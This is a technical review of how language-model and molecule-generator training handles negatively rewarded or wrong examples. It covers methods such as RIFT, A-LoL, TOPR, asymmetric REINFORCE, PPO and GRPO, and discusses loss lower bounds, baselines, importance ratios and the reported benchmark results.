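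A larger claim in the paper, a 19.1-point lead in pass@8 for the model in the first row, is probably due to a copying error. Pass@8 is the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers is right. All seven of the baseline's pass@8 scores are identical to its average accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B in another table.

The two methods also differed in more than their treatment of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for rejection sampling and 0.000002 for RIFT, and ran them in different software. In the first row, RIFT made about 1,125 updates and rejection sampling about 750. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so rejection sampling could move the weights about three times as far in total, which may have been too far.

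A further experiment supports this suspicion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained to reason at length, started at 43.0%. Rejection sampling lowered this to 37.9%, and log-loss on the dataset's own solutions lowered it to 21.3%, both at the higher learning rate. At the lower rate, DPO scored 42.8% and RIFT scored 44.0%, both close to the starting point. The style of the dataset's solutions could explain the drop to 21.3% but not the drop to 37.9%, because rejection sampling used the model's own answers.

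The size of the penalty made little difference. With rewards of -0.2, -0.5 and -0.8 for wrong answers, average accuracy was 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6 points over three runs. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the results would look the same if penalizing wrong answers had little effect at all. A run with a reward of 0 at RIFT's learning rate would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

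Some evidence suggests that the wrong answers help. RIFT's lead tended to be larger when more problems had both correct and wrong answers. It was 1.9 points when 32% of problems had both and 11.4 points when 85% did, but only 3.9 points when 87% did. Six comparisons with a doubtful baseline are also weak evidence. The results suggest that RIFT's penalty is safe to use, but its benefit over training on correct answers alone remains uncertain.

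### Signed weights for molecules

Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning, the method for molecule generators, compares signed and non-negative weights, which RIFT does not. In each round, a genetic search recombines and regenerates parts of good molecules with the generator's help. A program scores the new molecules, and the generator takes one fine-tuning step on them.

For the signed version, Wa and colleagues subtract the average score from each molecule's score and divide by the standard deviation. They then rescale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Because the weights sum to zero, the positive ones total 0.5 and the negative ones -0.5. If every molecule has the same loss, the weighted total is zero. It becomes negative once the molecules with below-average scores have a higher loss than those with above-average scores, which is what training is meant to do. With RIFT's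 rewards, the total would fall below zero much later. So the drop below zero in the signed run doesn't by itself indicate a problem. The steady decrease afterwards is consistent with the proof that the loss has no lower bound.

That proof also covers generators that don't compute an exact log-loss. Two of the three generators, GenMol and InVirtuoGen, train on an upper bound on that loss. Raising an upper bound can loosen the bound without making the bad molecule less likely.

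The table gives the average gain in shape score over each generator's usual optimiser.

| Update to the generator | SAFE-GPT | GenMol | InVirtuoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (genetic search only) | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Signed weights | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 0.088 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Equal weights on the best molecules so far | 0.119 | 0.016 | 0.076 |

On InVirtuoGen, training with signed weights scored 0.073 lower than training with equal weights on the best molecules, and also lower than leaving the generator untrained. On SAFE-GPT, the search alone produced almost all of the gain, so a harmful update would have been hard to detect. The differences on GenMol are too small to interpret because individual results often varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs.

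The training settings may also have limited the damage. Wa and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 and clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1.0. Clipping prevents sudden large steps, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction or put a lower bound on the loss, and AdamW already cancels most of the effect of a gradient's size. The number of updates probably matters more. A limit of 20,000 scored molecules, with about 100 to 128 per round, allows roughly 150 to 200 updates, or somewhat more if the generator repeats itself. At this learning rate, no weight can move much further than 0.002 in that many updates, so the drift has little time to do harm.

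InVirtuoGen had the same learning rate and clipping as the other two generators, and a similar number of updates, so these settings can't explain why signed weights hurt its performance and not theirs. The choice of training molecules may be the reason. The paper lists InVirtuoGen's signed run under elite selection, which keeps only the best molecules found so far, while the other two generators used signed weights on the whole batch. If the negative weights fell on molecules that were below average only within this elite set, training would have pushed the generator away from good molecules. Wa and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate, clipping or number of steps for the signed version, so this remains a guess.

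### Limiting the penalty

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the logarithm on failed answers but limit its weight. Their method, PEAR, fine-tunes a model on answers from another model before a stage of reinforcement learning. The loss on a failed answer is

loss = λ × G × log p

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and G is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training treats G as a constant when it computes the gradient, so m = λG, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

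For numerical stability, the method keeps the logarithm of G between -10 and 5, so G can't fall below about 0.000045. Once G reaches that minimum, the loss is log p times a tiny constant, and it still has no lower bound. The method also limits each token's contribution to the logarithm of G to between -0.08 and 0.3. A single bad token can therefore reduce G by at most about 8%, however improbable it becomes, and the push fades substantially only if many tokens in the answer lose probability.

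Zhang, Xu and colleagues used synthetic logic puzzles to compare fine-tuning on correct answers alone with fine-tuning on a mixture of 50,000 correct and 50,000 failed answers. The total amount of data and the later reinforcement learning were the same in both cases. After this training, the models that had also seen failures solved more puzzles on the first attempt. Because of these controls, the result is better evidence for the value of bad examples than the RIFT comparison, but it doesn't show how much the limits on G contributed.

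### Discarding the bad examples

The easiest way to avoid negative losses is to drop every example whose weight would be negative. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this in an early method called A-LoL. The method first trains a small network on top of a frozen reference model to predict the reward that model will earn on each prompt. An answer's advantage is its actual reward minus this prediction. A-LoL discards answers with a negative advantage and multiplies the log-loss of each remaining answer by its advantage and a clipped probability ratio. Both factors are positive, so the loss can't go below zero.

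On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, A-LoL discarded about 46,000 of the 143,000 answers that people had preferred to an alternative. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 answers with the lowest advantage and found that 26 were offensive or gave malicious advice. The average test reward was 57.3 for A-LoL, 51.9 for training with log-loss on all the preferred answers, and 58.6 for DPO, which also trained on the rejected answers.

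In a second experiment, the team trained chatbots on Reddit replies and scored the chatbots on qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL discarded 36% of a set of upvoted replies and 48% of a set of downvoted ones. The two resulting models scored almost the same, 3.15 and 3.14 out of 5.

In an ablation on the assistant data, Baheti and colleagues compared A-LoL's usual sampling, which draws high-advantage answers more often, with random sampling from the full dataset. One random version kept the negative advantages and another set them to zero. They conclude that removing the negative examples helped, and the usual sampling gave the highest reward. The only breakdown they report happened when they removed the clipping of the probability ratio, and the loss soon stopped being a valid number.

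Discarding negative examples also has drawbacks. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that it restores the bound on the objective but may leave few correct answers to train on when problems are hard. It also pushes the model to stay close to the one that produced the data, so the model can improve less before it needs new samples. *SIFR* (2026) describes a related problem in flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise. Repeated training with positive weights gives no explicit signal against low-reward samples and concentrates the model's output on a few high-reward ones until variety collapses. In the RIFT data, rejection sampling discarded 21,419 of the 32,000 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote for the NuminaMath problems.

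## Policy gradients on old samples with negative rewards

Multiplying an answer's log-loss by its reward gives the loss used in REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE also specifies where the answers come from. At each step the current model writes a response, a scorer gives it a reward, and the parameters move along

reward × gradient of log p

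where p is the probability of the whole response. Training then discards the response and samples a new one.

The rule comes from raising the expected reward, which is the sum of p × reward over all possible responses. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average of reward × gradient of log p over responses drawn from the current model. A batch of fresh samples gives an estimate of this average. In the corresponding loss, each response contributes -reward × log p, which has no lower bound when the reward is negative.

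### Fresh samples and stored samples

Training is on-policy if the current model generated the samples and off-policy if an older or different model did. Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so developers often train off-policy to use each one more than once.

Suppose a bad response with a reward of -1 had a probability of 0.2 at the start, and training has reduced it to 0.002. On-policy, the response now makes up 0.2% of samples, so the average gradient multiplier against it is 0.002. Its average contribution to the logged loss is p log p, which is about -0.012 and cannot fall below -0.37 for any p. Off-policy, with a fixed set of responses from the original model, it still makes up 20% of the data, so the average multiplier stays at 0.2, a hundred times as large. Its contribution to the loss is 0.2 × log p, which is about -1.24 and has no lower bound.

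The formula for a single response is the same whether the response is freshly sampled or stored. With fresh sampling, the model produces a negatively rewarded response less often as its probability falls, so the push to lower that probability fades. Training on stored samples lacks this protection because the response stays in the data however unlikely it becomes.

### The loss as a sum of KL terms

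In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues start from stored responses with rewards of +1 and -1. If μ is a response's probability under the model that wrote the data, the expected loss is

loss = (sum over good responses of μ × (-log p)) + (sum over bad responses of μ × log p)

As with the naive loss in the RIFT paper, a single bad response is enough to leave this total without a floor.

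They then subtract a constant c, the baseline, from every reward and rewrite the loss as

loss = constant + G × KL(good data ‖ model) - B × KL(bad data ‖ model) - c × KL(all data ‖ model)

When rewards are +1 and -1, G and B are the shares of good and bad responses. KL(data ‖ model) is the average of log(data probability / model probability) over responses from the data. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows without limit as the model's probability for some response in the data approaches zero.

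- The G term pulls the model towards the good responses, in the proportions in which the old model wrote them.
- The B term pushes the model away from the bad responses, with no limit on the distance.
- The c term pulls the model towards the whole dataset, good and bad alike, if c is negative. If c is positive, it pushes the model away from all of it.

### What a baseline changes

When a model trains on its own samples, subtracting a constant baseline c from every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient. The expected gradient of log p over those samples is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline only affects how much the estimate varies from batch to batch. With samples from a different policy, the expected gradient of log p generally isn't zero, and the baseline changes what the model learns.

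The table shows the weights for several baselines, and the total strength of the pull and the push when 30% of the responses are good.

| Baseline c | Weight, good | Weight, bad | Pull towards good data | Push from bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -1.5 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | -1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| -0.5 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| -1 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

At c = -0.5, training favors good responses more strongly than it penalizes bad ones, but the loss still has no lower bound. It becomes bounded below only at c = -1, where bad responses have zero weight and the method becomes ordinary training on good examples.

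The KL form gives the same numbers as the baseline of -0.5. Apart from a constant, KL(all data ‖ model) is 0.3 times the KL for good data plus 0.7 times the KL for bad data. Penalizing it with weight 0.5 therefore adds 0.15 to the pull toward good data and takes 0.35 off the push away from bad data.

### Weighting bad responses by how likely they still are

Importance sampling is the standard correction for old samples. It multiplies each response's gradient by the ratio p / μ, its current probability divided by its original one. A response that has become a hundred times less likely gets a weight of 0.01, because fresh sampling would produce it a hundredth as often on average. With these ratios, a constant baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives.

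The drawback is high variance. The ratio for a response is the product of one ratio per token, so over hundreds of tokens it can become very large, and a single response can then dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling prevents large weights by capping the ratio at 1, but a good response that the model rarely writes still gets a tiny weight, so the model is slow to learn it.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore apply the capped ratio only to bad responses and train on good ones at full weight, a method they call TOPR. The table gives the size of the gradient multiplier for rewards of +1 and -1.

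| Method | Good, ratio 0.01 | Good, ratio 5 | Bad, ratio 0.01 | Bad, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good examples only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full importance sampling | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

For a bad response whose ratio x is at most 1, the loss that has TOPR's gradient is x, which starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero. The loss in a training log may look quite different, because code can produce the same gradient by treating the ratio as a constant and multiplying log p by it. For a response that began with log p = -100, the logged loss is then -100 at first and about -1.05 when the ratio has fallen to 0.01. It stays negative and rises towards zero as the response's probability approaches zero.

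The weight must be able to reach zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is unbounded if any reward is negative and the weight has a positive minimum, as it does in PEAR.

Because the ratio covers the whole response, the penalty can become small before any single token's probability has changed much. If every token in a 200-token solution loses 2% of its probability, the ratio is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 0.018. TOPR therefore penalizes long responses fairly gently.

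TOPR has the same ideal solution as training on good examples alone, at least when rewards are +1 or -1 and the model can set the probability of each response separately. Both losses are then lowest when bad responses have zero probability and good ones keep their original proportions. Any advantage of TOPR must come from moving toward this solution faster, or from how training on bad responses affects the model's answers to other problems.

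### Tests on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. The model generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH, which come from high-school competitions. Correct solutions got a reward of +1 and wrong ones -1, with no baseline. The team then trained the model for one pass over the stored solutions, with a learning rate of 0.0000005, gradients clipped to a norm of 1.0 and no KL penalty.

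On GSM8K, where about a third of the solutions were wrong, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's output no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which it had learned from the examples in the prompt. Clipping didn't prevent the collapse. The run was also long. With eight solutions per update, one pass would take about 15,000 updates, while the molecule generators were trained with signed weights for only 150 to 200 updates and suffered limited damage.

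DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem, did well but ended clearly below TOPR. PPO, which stops adjusting a response's probability once its ratio has moved more than 20% in the intended direction, made little progress. The comparison may be unfair to PPO because the paper computes the ratio over the whole response, so a 200-token response reaches the 20% limit when each token's probability has changed by only about 0.1%. PPO for language models usually limits each token's ratio separately.

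Removing the wrong solutions kept training stable but gave lower accuracy than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt.

To find the best balance, the team built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions, with 10% and 50% correct, and varied the baseline. If a share s of the data is good, the good examples' share of the total weight is

s(1 - c) / (s(1 - c) + (1 - s)(1 + c))

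TOPR did best when good solutions carried 10 to 20% of the total absolute weight, regardless of the dataset, and its accuracy dropped markedly when their share exceeded 50%. For the half-correct dataset, a share of 15% means a baseline of c = 0.7, which gives good solutions a weight of 0.3 and bad ones a weight of -1.7. Plain REINFORCE would be unlikely to stay stable for long with these weights.

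One reason for the result may be how correct and wrong solutions are distributed across problems. A problem that the model solves 15 times out of 16 supplies 15 correct solutions, while a hard one supplies one or none, so training on correct solutions concentrates on what the model can already do. Wrong solutions come mostly from the hard problems. Over repeated rounds of training, Le Roux and colleagues therefore kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

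TOPR's special treatment of good examples mattered mainly when those examples were rare. When the effective share of good solutions was low, truncated importance sampling lowered the probability of nearly everything in the data and couldn't recover, whereas TOPR could. When the share was high, the two methods performed about equally well, and the best truncated run on GSM8K slightly beat the best TOPR run.

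Full importance sampling matched TOPR under the default settings, although its gradients kept growing. The team then raised the share of wrong solutions to 60% and loosened the clipping limit from 1 to 100. With these changes, full importance sampling raised the model's share of bad output from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the original model.

In a final experiment, the 8B model was trained on 480,000 judgements written by a 70B model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were right. TOPR raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9% and cut the share of unreadable verdicts from 34.2% to 0.9%. Using these verdicts to weight a vote among 32 solutions gave 61.5% correct answers, compared with 55.5% for a plain majority vote.

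### Lowering the baseline instead

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the ratios and study the effect of the baseline alone. They prove that when each response has its own logit, where training ends up depends on whether the baseline V is below the average reward of the stored data.

This invented example applies their formula to three responses, A, B and C. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.40.

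| Baseline V | Final p of A | Final p of B | Final p of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At V = 0.4, the model ends up writing only A and never recovers the best response, C. Each step changes a response's logit by μ × (reward - V) minus p × (average reward - V), in units of the learning rate. The second term holds back responses that have become too likely. When V equals the average reward, as it does here, that term is zero, and the three logits change by 0.07, -0.10 and 0.03 at every step. A's logit rises fastest, mostly because the old model wrote A so often.

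In the row for V = 0.2, B has a negative weight, so the loss has no lower bound and keeps falling. The probabilities still settle, and only B's logit keeps drifting down relative to the others. This drift is harmless when each response has its own logit, but in a language model it changes weights that all responses share.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, with eight solutions per problem and rewards of +1 and -1. They replaced the sampling model with the current one every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was each problem's average reward, but training was much more stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower. For a problem with four right and four wrong solutions, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights only from 1 and -1 to 1.1 and -0.9. Training accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached the average from below, then collapsed when the baseline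 reached the average.

Even a small reduction in the baseline can matter because it adds a term to REINFORCE that imitates all the old responses, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 is the same as adding ordinary log-loss on every response with a weight of 0.1. Conversely, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that a baseline above the average reward amounts to adding gradient ascent on the samples.

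Arnal and colleagues conclude that off-policy training should emphasise good responses, while TOPR did best with most of the weight on bad ones. The two results are compatible because heavy negative weights are useful only if the push against a bad response fades out, as it does in TOPR but not in Arnal and colleagues' method.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared the lowered baseline with GRPO, a relative of PPO whose baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The lowered baseline was 9 points better on MATH problems but 4 to 5 points worse on two of the four sets of harder competition problems.

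### Whether KL penalties ignore the bad examples

Le Roux and colleagues argue that early stopping, baselines and KL penalties all stabilise REINFORCE by wholly or partly ignoring bad responses, which limits how much a model can learn from old data. This is exactly right for baselines, as the weights show, and for a penalty on KL(all data ‖ model), which is a baseline in another form. It is less accurate for early stopping, which also cuts short the learning from good responses.

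The KL penalty in most reinforcement learning is measured from the model to a reference and averaged over the model's own samples, so it increases little when the model stops producing a response. If a model matches the reference except that it drops a response with probability 0.2 and rescales the rest, the penalty is only 0.22, even though that response's log p is minus infinity. Adding this penalty as a separate term therefore doesn't bound the loss from below. It can still discourage a collapse into repeated text, because the reference model would assign that text low probability.

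Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse a version that does provide a floor. It puts the penalty inside the reward:

adjusted reward = reward - β × log(p / p_ref)

Each response's weight is its adjusted reward minus the average adjusted reward for the same prompt. As a bad response becomes less likely, its adjusted reward rises, so the update lowers its probability less strongly and eventually starts to raise it. With rewards of +1 and -1 and β = 0.1, the weights reach zero when the odds of a bad response against a good one have fallen by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Cao and colleagues prove that this update is the gradient of the variance of the adjusted rewards, divided by 2β. Because a variance is never negative, the method minimises a loss that is bounded below by zero, even though some of its weights are negative.

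This penalty sets a target for how unlikely bad responses should become, rather than ignoring them, and at small β that target is very low. The argument by Le Roux and colleagues is therefore too broad, and their experiments can't support it because none of the runs used a KL penalty. TOPR also ignores bad responses, but only those that the model has already become unlikely to write.

Cao and colleagues also explain that a lowered baseline is useful when the old data don't cover every model that training could produce. Their guarantee of a good result otherwise requires that coverage. Lowering the baseline adds an imitation term that keeps training away from responses about which the data contain little evidence, so the trained model is guaranteed to do about as well as any model that the data cover well. The proof needs the KL penalty inside the reward, so it doesn't cover the runs by Arnal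 and colleagues, which had none.

### Stale responses in large training systems

Large systems often generate responses on some machines while others update the model, so the responses are out of date by the time the model trains on them. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to train on such responses without storing their original probabilities, which rules out importance ratios. Their simplest loss multiplies each response's average token log-loss by its advantage (its reward minus the group's average reward). Training with this loss collapsed on all three models they tried.

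The table compares two remedies by their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. One multiplies negative advantages by 0.2, a value taken from RIFT. The other, ASymPO, divides each response's loss by the current value of that loss, treated as a constant.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed advantages | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Negative advantages × 0.2 | 36.4% | 29.6% | 45.5% |
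| ASymPO | 37.0% | 31.7% | 45.1% |
| GRPO, with stored probabilities | 37.5% | 30.8% | 45.5% |

Under ASymPO, each response contributes its advantage to the logged loss, and the advantages in a group cancel. The logged loss is therefore always zero and can't be used to track training. The multiplier on a bad response is the size of its advantage divided by -log p, so the push fades slowly as p falls, and the underlying loss has no lower bound. Multiplying by 0.2 instead gives a push that doesn't fade. Both multipliers were enough for three passes over 4,000 problems.

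Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to old bad responses whose log-loss has grown so large that they dominate the total loss. But the size of a loss doesn't determine its gradient. A more likely cause is that the gradient lowering the probability of bad tokens stays large when they are already rare, while the gradient raising the probability of good tokens shrinks as they become likely.

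DeepSeek trained one of its models with a simpler rule, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes as a mask that drops a response if its advantage is negative and its tokens' log-probabilities have fallen, on average, by more than a set threshold since sampling. The mask never drops a response with a positive advantage. It resembles TOPR, but with a sudden cut-off instead of a gradual one. Because it averages over tokens, long responses don't reach the threshold merely by being long. DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs.

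Large changes can cancel out in an average, though. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that if one token becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the average change in log-probability is zero. Their mask averages the absolute changes instead. They trained two Qwen3.5 models with GRPO and measured average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Mask | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
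|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Average change | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| Average absolute change | 63.5% | 70.4% |

Both masks in this comparison drop good responses as well as bad ones, so the gains don't come from treating bad responses differently. Some of the damage from stale data may have little to do with negative rewards.

Capping the importance ratios doesn't always prevent collapse either. *Stable Asynchrony* used truncated importance sampling to train a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The model trained on responses that were ten steps out of date, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 50 steps.

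## Clipped policy gradients on fresh samples: PPO and GRPO

Old samples do the most damage when a model trains on them for a long time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses each batch of samples for only a few updates, limits how far those updates can usefully change a probability, and then draws a new batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games, and developers later adopted it for language models. Its loss contains a probability ratio where REINFORCE has a logarithm, so the signs are the reverse of REINFORCE's, with a negative loss for good examples and a positive loss for bad ones.

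### The clipped loss

Let x be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of x × A and clip(x) × A, where clip(x) is x confined to the range from 1 - ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. With the sign flipped to give a loss, the formula splits into two cases, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives:

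loss on a good token (A > 0) = -A × min(x, 1 + ε)

loss on a bad token (A < 0) = |A| × max(x, 1 - ε)

The table gives the loss and the gradient multiplier m for advantages of 1 and -1.

| Ratio x | Good token: loss | Good token: m | Bad token: loss | Bad token: m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | -0.9 | -0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | -1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
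| 100 | -1.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Every token starts at x = 1. Training can then lower the loss on a good token from -A to -(1 + ε)A, and the loss on a bad token from |A| to (1 - ε)|A|. A negative loss in PPO therefore comes from a good token and is bounded below. The loss on a bad token would be bounded below even without clipping, because x is a ratio of probabilities and can't be negative. Clipping raises that lower bound from 0 to (1 - ε)|A|.

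When the ratio x is 1, the gradient is the same as in REINFORCE, so the multiplier on a bad token is |A| regardless of the token's probability. The gradient becomes zero once the token has lost a fifth of its probability, but the next batch resets the ratio to 1. A bad token that appeared in every batch could lose a fifth of its probability each time, and after 31 batches it would have a thousandth of its original probability. Fresh sampling slows this decline, as it does in REINFORCE.

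Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping, the average was -0.39, because the policy for one robot ended up far worse than random. With a KL penalty instead of clipping, the best average was 0.74. They also report, without figures, that taking several steps on REINFORCE's log p loss did no better than using the unclipped ratio.

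### Four answers to one question

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped loss but drops the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward - mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the ratio for whole answers, while most later papers compute it for each token and give all tokens in an answer the same advantage.

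Suppose two of four answers are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 for the right answers and -1 for the wrong ones. The last two columns show invented ratios after a few updates, with ε = 0.2.

| Answer | Advantage | Loss at ratio 1 | Later ratio | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | -1 | 1.1 | -1.1 |
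| Right | 1 | -1 | 1.3 | -1.2 |
| Wrong | -1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | -1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | | -0.15 |

At ratio 1 the losses sum to exactly zero, but the model still learns because their gradients don't cancel. If each answer were a single token, and the samples were "8" twice and "7" twice, one step would raise the logit of "8" by half the learning rate, lower the logit of "7" by the same amount and leave all other logits unchanged.

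The average for this group can't fall below -0.2, which it reaches when both right answers are at -1.2 and both wrong ones at 0.8. No other mix of right and wrong answers can give a lower average at this ε.

The size of each advantage depends on how many answers in the group are right. If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets -0.58. If three are right, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets -1.73. A wrong answer to an easy question therefore gets three times the penalty of a wrong answer to a hard one.

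### Reading the training log

A policy loss near zero gives almost no information about how well the model is doing. When every ratio is 1, the loss is zero whether the model solves a tenth of its problems or nine tenths. Every ratio is exactly 1 if a system makes one update per batch and computes both probabilities in the same way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping then has no effect, even when it is switched on.

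Other terms can also move the logged number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard GRPO code puts the KL penalty in the loss. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates the KL for an answer as

p_ref / p - log(p_ref / p) - 1

GRPO's KL penalty is never negative, and it is zero when the model and the reference model give the answer the same probability. A GRPO loss that starts at zero and rises slowly may therefore be rising only because the model is moving away from its reference.

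Answer length also affects the loss. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that averages over all tokens in a group instead of over answers. If each right answer in the example has 200 tokens and each wrong one has 400, the loss at ratio 1 is (-400 + 800) / 1,200, or 0.33. Longer wrong answers would raise it further.

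Average reward, accuracy on held-out problems and the share of clipped tokens measure progress better than the loss does. The loss is more useful as a warning, because a sudden large positive value often means that a token with a negative advantage has become far more likely than it was when it was sampled.

### Bad tokens that become more likely

A bad token that has gained probability should lose it again, so clipping puts no limit on its loss. Schulman and colleagues designed the objective to ignore a change in the ratio beyond the limits if the change would improve the objective, but to count it if it makes the objective worse.

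The push can be very large, though. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 when the model generated it, and updates on other text have since raised that to 0.1. With A = -1, the loss is 100 and the push on the token's logit is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Under log p or the unlikelihood loss, this push never exceeds 1, so the warnings about exploding gradients are better founded here.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) sorts updates by the sign of the advantage and whether the token's probability has risen or fallen. It finds that only one of the four combinations has no bound, a negative advantage with a higher probability. It adds that the token may be a correct step in a failed answer, and that a large update could push its probability towards zero.

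While training a reasoning model on computers spread around the world, the company Prime Intellect found that large ratios on tokens with negative advantages were a major cause of instability. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) therefore sets an upper bound on the ratio for these tokens. The bound must be higher than 1 + ε so that the model can still move a long way from bad answers, but low enough to exclude ratios of a hundred or more. *DCPO* (2025) caps the ratio at 10 for tokens with positive or negative advantages. If the code simply clamps the ratio, the loss is constant above the cap, so its gradient there is zero. A token with a negative advantage that has become more than ten times as likely then gets no correction until the model samples it again.

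DeepSeek's mask removes the gradient from bad answers that have become much less likely since sampling. Clipping already does this for tokens that have lost more than a fifth of their probability, so the mask only affects the remaining tokens, including any that have become more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, while bad answers that it would no longer write can mislead or destabilise it. DeepSeek takes the old probabilities directly from the software that generated the answers, so the mask also responds to differences between that software and the training code.

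### Training on wrong answers alone

Penalties on wrong answers can improve a model even when the loss contains almost nothing else. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set and updated it only on the wrong ones. Apart from a tiny bonus for varied output, their loss on each token is max(x, 0.8), where x is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. The loss stays near 1 and can't go below 0.8. When x is 1, the gradient of the token's log-probability is multiplied by 1, rather than by the token's probability as in their analysis, so a rare token that the model samples is pushed down with nearly full force.

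The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 1 or 256 attempts was right.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
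| Both, right answers × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

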